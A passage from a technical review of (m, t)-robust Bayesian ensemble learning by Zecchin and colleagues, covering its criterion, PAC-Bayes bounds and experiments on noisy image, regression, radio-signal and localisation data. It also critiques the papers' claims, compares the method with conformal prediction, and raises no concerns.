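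J_(m,t)(q) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ −log_t( (1/m) · Σⱼ p(xᵢ | θⱼ) ) ] + (m/β) · KL(q ‖ p), with θ₁, …, θ_m drawn independently from q

The criterion reduces to standard Bayesian learning when m = 1 and t = 1, to PACm when t = 1 and m is greater than 1, and to a robust criterion for single models when m = 1 and t is below 1. The Rényi penalty for a wrong prior can replace the KL term.

Choosing m and t separately can mislead, because the two interact. In the earlier two-point example, at t = 0.5 and with the prior ignored, the losses are:

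| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| All weight on θ = 2 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Even split between −2 and +2 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

With m = 1, one model on a single peak does as well as the split, so training can treat half of the valid data as outliers. Scoring two models together is enough to favour the split, whereas three were needed with the log-loss. A lower t helps because the loss for a pair that misses a data point is now at most 2.

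At t = 0, the loss is 1 minus the average probability, which does not depend on m. The split and the single model at +2 both score 0.80 for every m, so the loss no longer favors the split. A small t therefore removes part of the benefit of a large m.

If P is the average probability that the m models give a data point, the gradient of the loss for that point is P^(1−t) times a weighted average of the models' log-loss gradients, where each model's weight is its share of the total probability. Suppose one model in ten gives a valid point a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.001, so P is 0.09. At t = 0.5, the point's weight, P^(1−t), is 0.30, and nearly all of it goes to the model that gives the point 0.9. At the same t, a point to which every model gives 0.0001 has a weight of 0.01.

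### Two ways to minimise it

When the parameter vector is small, q can take any shape. Setting the derivative of the criterion to zero gives

q(θ) is proportional to p(θ) · exp( (β/n) · Σᵢ E[ log_t( (p(xᵢ | θ) + Σⱼ p(xᵢ | θⱼ)) / m ) ] )

where the inner sum runs over m − 1 other models drawn from q. (The paper has β in place of β/n, which fits a summed loss.) With m = 1, t = 1 and β = n this is Bayes' rule. For larger m, q appears on both sides, so the group starts from some q, computes the right-hand side, moves part of the way towards it and repeats.

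They used this method for an example with a single parameter, allowing 500 values between −30 and 30. It doesn't scale well because at m = 10, the exact average for each value would run over 500⁹ combinations of the other nine models, about 2 × 10²⁴. A solution is also only a point where the criterion is flat, which need not be its minimum.

For neural networks, the group trains the means and variances of q's normal distributions by gradient descent. Each step draws random numbers from a standard normal distribution, multiplies them by the current standard deviations and adds the current means. This method, called the reparametrisation trick, produces a parameter vector that depends smoothly on the means and standard deviations, so the computer can differentiate the loss with respect to them. The program draws m vectors this way, averages their probabilities, applies the t-logarithm and adds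 the KL penalty, which has a simple formula for normal distributions.

### What the bound guarantees

Zecchin and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes bound for the criterion. Like the earlier bound, it holds for every q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss on new corrupted data ≤ J_(m,t)(q) + R

loss on clean data ≤ (J_(m,t)(q) + R) / (1 − ε) + ε/(1 − ε) · (C^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t)

Both losses are t-log-losses of the full ensemble. C is the highest probability or density that any model can give to a data point, and ε is the contamination ratio. We get the second line from the first by subtracting the outliers' share of the loss and dividing by 1 − ε. The outliers' loss is unknown, so the proof uses its lowest possible value, which produces the last term.

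For a classifier, this last term is zero, because no probability exceeds 1. The bound on clean data is still loose, since J includes the loss on the outliers. In the ten-class example with obvious images and t = 0.5, the best prediction has an average loss of 0.53 on corrupted data and 0.015 on clean data. Even with J = 0.53 and R = 0, the bound on the clean loss would be 0.76, about 50 times the actual clean loss.

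The remainder is R = (1/β) · ( log E[e^(βΔ)] + log(1/δ) ), where Δ is the difference between training and expected performance for models drawn from the prior. R therefore depends on the unknown data distribution. Because Δ averages zero, Jensen's inequality implies that the first logarithm is never negative, so R is at least log(1/δ)/β. For β = 1 and δ = 0.05 this is 3.0, which is more than the loss's maximum of 2 at t = 0.5. With β fixed, the gap in the bound can't vanish as the data set grows, although Zecchin and colleagues write that it does.

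The bounded loss partly solves the problem for classifiers. The t-log-loss lies between 0 and 1/(1 − t), so the standard inequality for bounded losses limits R to β/(8n(1 − t)²) + log(1/δ)/β. With 60,000 training examples, t = 0.5 and β = √n, or about 245, this limit is only 0.014. However, the KL penalty can still make the bound too loose to be useful. With m = 10, a KL divergence of 50 adds 2, the maximum value of the loss, even though it averages only 0.003 for each of the radio classifier's 16,404 parameters. The bound on clean data also requires ε, which users seldom know. The bound is a reason to minimise the criterion, but in practice it doesn't certify how well a trained network will perform.

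It also covers only the t-log-loss, and a low t-log-loss does not guarantee a low log-loss. In the group's counterexample, one outcome has probability 1 − 1/k, and the remaining 1/k is spread evenly over 2^(k²) other outcomes. As k grows, the lowest achievable log-loss grows without limit, but the lowest achievable t-log-loss falls to zero, because the rare outcomes have total probability 1/k and each has a t-log-loss of at most 1/(1 − t).

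For k = 10 and t = 0.5, the prediction with the best t-log-loss has a t-log-loss of about 0.2 and a log-loss of 14.3. The true distribution has a log-loss of 7.3, so about half of the 14.3 is unavoidable and sharpening adds the rest.

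## What the experiments found

The PAC-Bayes bound gives little indication of how a trained network will perform, so the case for (m, t)-robust Bayesian learning rests on experiments. Zecchin and colleagues ran all the tests below themselves, using small models and outliers they added on purpose. Most of the tests change m and t together or change only one of them.

### Five points and an outlier

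The only test with printed results for every combination of m and t uses artificial data. Zecchin and colleagues drew five points from a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 2, one centred at 2 with 70% of the probability and the other centred at −2. They added an outlier from a distribution centred at −8. Each model is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the prior for its centre has mean 0 and variance 9. No single model fits the mixture, but an average of many can match it exactly, so the test suits ensembles.

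The experiments measured the total variation distance between the ensemble's prediction and the true distribution without outliers. This distance is half the area between the two density curves, which equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
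|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| t = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| t = 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

With the log-loss (t = 1), raising m from 1 to 10 reduces the distance from 0.59 to 0.34. Lowering t to 0.5 reduces it to 0.18 with m = 1 and to 0.19 with m = 10, so scoring several models together adds almost nothing here once t is low. It helps when t is too high, for example at t = 0.9, which is somewhat useful because nobody knows the best t in advance. The paper's main text gives only the 0.59 result for m = 1, and the good results for m = 1 with a bounded loss are in the appendix.

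The prior also accounts for much of the result. Without any training, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, which is a distance of 0.22 from the truth. No setting with t = 0.7 or higher gets closer. Lowering t reduces the effect of the outlier, but it also limits how far the valid points can move q away from the prior. At m = 1 and t = 0.1, a single data point can raise one model's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.6, whereas with the log-loss there is no limit. The test can't separate the benefit of resisting the outlier from the benefit of learning less from five points.

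### A regression with two branches

The second test adds outliers to a regression problem like the two-branch problem from Morningstar and colleagues. For each input, the output lies near one of two curves that mirror each other around zero, and the outliers lie close to zero. A small neural network predicts the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and training uses m = 20.

The total variation distance (multiplied by 10,000) is 1.38 with clean data and t = 1. With 10% outliers, it is 2.15 at t = 1, 1.88 at t = 0.9 and 1.79 at t = 0.8. Lowering t to 0.8 therefore reverses 47% of the increase caused by the outliers, although Zecchin and colleagues write that it "almost completely suppresses" them. Both could be true if the lower t removed the outliers from the prediction but made the rest of the fit worse. Training at t = 0.8 on clean data would have tested this, but they don't report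 doing so.

The printed distances are too small to be ordinary total variation distances. If a prediction matched the truth except for moving a tenth of its probability onto these outliers, its distance from the truth would be roughly 0.09, about 400 times the printed 0.000215. The printed values must be on another scale, so only comparisons among them are meaningful. The test also has no result for m = 1 with a bounded loss.

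### Images with wrong labels

In the classification experiments, Zecchin and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the training images and tested on clean ones. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (Extended MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They deliberately used networks too small for the task, such as one with a single hidden layer of 25 units for MNIST. The plotted accuracies on CIFAR-10 are only around 40% to 50%.

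They compared training at m = 10 with the same method at m = 1, which they call a robust Gibbs predictor, and with a deep ensemble of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. With a well-chosen t, the m = 10 method was more accurate than both on all three data sets, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was far lower than the deep ensemble's. The paper shows these results as curves and does not print the values.

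The appendix groups the deep ensemble with the methods that use the ordinary log-loss. When 30% of the labels are wrong, this loss makes a classifier underconfident, however many networks it averages, so the deep ensemble was at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore can't show whether joint training is better than separate training. To test that, the group would have had to train the ten separate networks with the bounded loss as well.

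The comparison with m = 1 better isolates the effect of m, since both sides use the same loss. But a Gibbs predictor also makes each prediction with a single network. If the group evaluated the m = 1 model that way, some of the advantage at m = 10 comes from averaging ten networks at test time, which is also possible with a q trained at m = 1.

The clearest evidence about t comes from the CIFAR-10 training images. With m = 10 and t = 1, the network gave correct and wrong labels similar probabilities, so it had partly learned the wrong ones. At t = 0.7, the probabilities differed more and the network fitted the correct labels better, which is the effect the bounded loss should have.

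### House prices

The group used the same California data and small network as in the shifted-prior test, but replaced up to 30% of the training prices with random ones. (The text gives m = 5, but the plots are labelled m = 10.) Without outliers, t = 1 worked best, and the method had a lower negative log-likelihood than both the deep ensemble and the m = 1 version. All three used the log-loss in this case, so t can't explain the advantage. With outliers, a suitable t kept the negative log-likelihood close to its value without them.

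Zecchin and colleagues add that the best t was "observed to increase" with the share of outliers. This is surprising because a higher t gives outliers more influence. It also conflicts with their finding that t = 1 is best on clean data, because the best value could then only stay the same or fall when outliers appear. The most likely explanation is that they meant "decrease".

### Recognising radio signals

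In the wireless paper, Zecchin and colleagues first trained a classifier to recognise a signal's modulation, the scheme a transmitter uses to encode bits in a radio wave. They used simulated signals with eight digital schemes. They added a second signal to half of the training examples to imitate interference from another transmitter, but the test signals had no interference. Their slides show the same results but list the share of corrupted signals as 30%.

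The lowest ECE, at t = 0.7, was a fifth of the value for "conventional Bayesian learning (t = 1)". Elsewhere in the paper, that term also means m = 1, so m may differ in this comparison too. The paper also reports a 5% gain in accuracy, probably over ordinary, frequentist training, since the passage begins with that comparison. It doesn't name the baseline or say whether the gain is in percentage points. The slides attribute the better calibration to t < 1 and the better accuracy to m > 1.

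### Locating a transmitter

In the localisation test, models estimate a transmitter's position from its signal strength at many receivers. The test used three real data sets: 25,638 messages from vehicles in a rural area of Belgium, 9,494 Wi-Fi measurements from a university building in Sydney, and 21,049 from three university buildings in Spain. Each model predicts a normal distribution around one position, so it can't represent two separate possible locations for a device.

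Without outliers and with t = 1, only m changes. The negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, were:

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Belgium | 1.70 ± 1.03 | −0.43 ± 0.61 | −1.59 ± 0.36 |
| Sydney | 4.33 ± 2.32 | 2.25 ± 1.69 | 2.17 ± 1.76 |
| Spain | 4.86 ± 1.02 | 2.74 ± 0.46 | 1.44 ± 0.33 |

These results are the strongest evidence for scoring several models together. The drop of 3.29 on the rural data means the typical probability density at the correct position rose about 27-fold. Increasing m from 1 to 2 produced more than 60% of the gain on the rural and Spanish data and nearly all of it in Sydney, where the results also varied most.

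Some of the gain may simply come from giving every model the same narrow variance of 0.01, which heavily penalizes a single network with larger errors. An ensemble can widen the prediction by spreading out its members, but so could a single network that learned its own variance, which the group did not test. However, a wider single peak would not explain one rural example, in which the m = 10 predictor picked out two separate areas, one of which contained the transmitter.

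The group then replaced up to half of the training positions with random ones and measured the mean squared error of the predicted position. The error grew most for the ensemble with m = 10 and t = 1, since it learned the outliers too. Lowering t to 0.96 corrected this, but an ordinary single network trained with t = 0.99 also stayed accurate. The first version of the paper, posted by Zecchin and colleagues in July 2022, did not include this single network, so the ensemble with t = 0.96 seemed to have no simpler alternative.

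Mean squared error is a poor way to compare the two, since it uses only the average of the predicted distribution. If an ensemble correctly finds two areas where the device could be, the average can fall between them, where the device is unlikely to be. The ensemble would score better on negative log-likelihood for finding both areas, but the paper reports that measure only for data without outliers. No result shows whether the large gains from m persist when the positions are corrupted and t is below 1.

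### Simulating a radio channel

In the last wireless test, a small neural network learned to generate channel responses, which describe how echoes spread a radio signal over time. In 20% of the training examples, the spread was three times as long as in the rest. The group measured the error with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity between generated and real samples with the similarity within each group. With m = 4 and t below 0.85, the error was almost half that of ordinary training with the log-loss.

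The trained models were also better at telling normal responses from the long ones, and this improved further as t fell. This fits the purpose of the bounded loss, but the comparison changes m, t and the use of Bayesian learning together. The test also did not compare the ensemble with a single network trained with a bounded loss, so it can't show that the ensemble was necessary.

### Choosing t without clean data

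The best t differed widely between tests, from 0.3 or lower in the five-point example to between 0.96 and 1 for localisation. One reason is that probability densities can be extremely small. At t = 0.96, a point ten standard deviations from a model's prediction has 14% of the training weight of a point that the model predicts exactly. At t = 0.7, it has less than a millionth. A value that works for classification could therefore give almost no weight to most of the data early in a regression network's training, when its predictions are still poor.

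In the image and housing tests, Zecchin and colleagues tried many values of t and plotted how each performed on clean test data. For localisation, they chose the best-performing value between 0.95 and 1. They suggest using validation data to choose t in practice and leave an automatic rule to future work.

Validation data may be corrupted too, in which case the engineer can still choose t by accuracy, but calibration can be misleading. If 30% of the validation labels in a ten-class problem are redrawn at random, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.7a + 0.03, so the more accurate classifier still scores higher. But a perfectly accurate classifier with 73% confidence would appear perfectly calibrated, while one with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.27. On clean data, these results would be reversed. Choosing t by calibration would therefore favour the log-loss,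 and the engineer would need some data with carefully checked labels to avoid this.

Users of other robust methods must choose similar settings. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, review methods that protect a wireless system against a chosen range of errors in its assumptions. They report that there is no general rule for choosing this range. Too wide a range makes the method overly cautious, while too narrow a range gives little protection.

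### The unclear weight of the prior

The printed values of β make the neural-network tests hard to interpret. For the image tests, *Robust PACm* gives β = 0.1, and its formula adds (m/β) · KL to the average loss. With m = 10, the penalty is 100 · KL. At t = 0.5 the loss lies between 0 and 2, so training can't lower it by more than 2, and KL can't exceed 0.02 at the minimum. The total KL for ten independent models can't exceed 0.2.

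By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.32 here. Ten untrained networks are right 10% of the time on average, so the trained ensemble could reach at most 42% accuracy. The MNIST accuracies in the paper's plot are well above that, so the penalty must have had less weight in the program than in the printed formula.

A possible explanation comes from the slides, where β multiplies the penalty instead of dividing it. Both the slides and the wireless paper use β = 0.01 for recognising signals. Leaving aside the factor m, this would make the penalty 100 times as strong as in Bayes' rule under the paper's formula, but one-hundredth as strong under the slides' formula. If the slides are right, the "conventional Bayesian" baseline is close to ordinary training. According to the slides, changing β can itself partly compensate for a wrong model. The group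 has published the code for the wireless tests, which should show which version it used.

### The cost of several models

Training takes more computation as m grows, and the group used m = 4 for recognising signals because larger values brought no further gain. Prediction also requires running several models, ten for recognising signals and 50 for localisation and channel simulation. The device must store a mean and a variance for every parameter, twice as many numbers as for one network.

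A device that can run a small network ten times per prediction could probably run one network that needs ten times the computation, if it has the memory. This weakens the argument that small devices need the method because they can't run a larger network. The image and signal-recognition tests don't include such a network. For localisation, a larger network of the same kind would not help, because it would still predict a single peak. A single network that outputs several peaks might help, but the group did not test that either.

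### From robust training to conformal prediction

The wireless paper by Zecchin and colleagues has had limited uptake, with 18 citations in Scopus. Simeone's group soon began to stress what the method can't guarantee. In *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (December 2022), Cohen, Park and colleagues wrote that experiments had shown robust Bayesian learning to "partly address" misspecification, but that it offers no formal guarantee of calibration when the model is wrong. Park and Simeone co-wrote this paper and the earlier two.

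Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose an engineer wants the set to contain the correct modulation scheme at least 90% of the time and has 99 labelled signals not used in training. The engineer computes the trained model's log-loss on the correct scheme for each signal and takes the 90th smallest loss as the threshold. For a new signal, the set contains every scheme whose log-loss is at or below the threshold.

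The 90% guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, provided the order of the held-out signals and the new one carries no information, as when they all come independently from the same source. A poor model makes the sets larger without making errors more frequent. The guarantee is an average over signals, so the sets may fail more often for some kinds of signal than for others. Cohen and colleagues apply the method to models trained with both ordinary and Bayesian learning, so it could also work with an ensemble trained with the (m, t) criterion.

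Outliers cause trouble here too. If ten of the 99 held-out signals are mislabeled and have the ten highest losses, the 90th smallest loss belongs to one of them. The threshold may then be so high that the sets contain nearly every scheme, which would make them of little use even though they would still include the correct answer.

In January 2025, Seonghoon Yoo, Park, Petar Popovski, Joonhyuk Kang and Simeone addressed another weakness of conformal prediction in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Unlike Bayesian learning, conformal prediction works with a pre-trained model, but it needs held-out data, and a network operator may only have data from other conditions, such as a different mix of walking and driving users. Their method uses information about the conditions to estimate how much more or less common each input has become, and weights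 the held-out data accordingly. It assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Randomly wrong labels violate this assumption, so the method does not replace the bounded loss.
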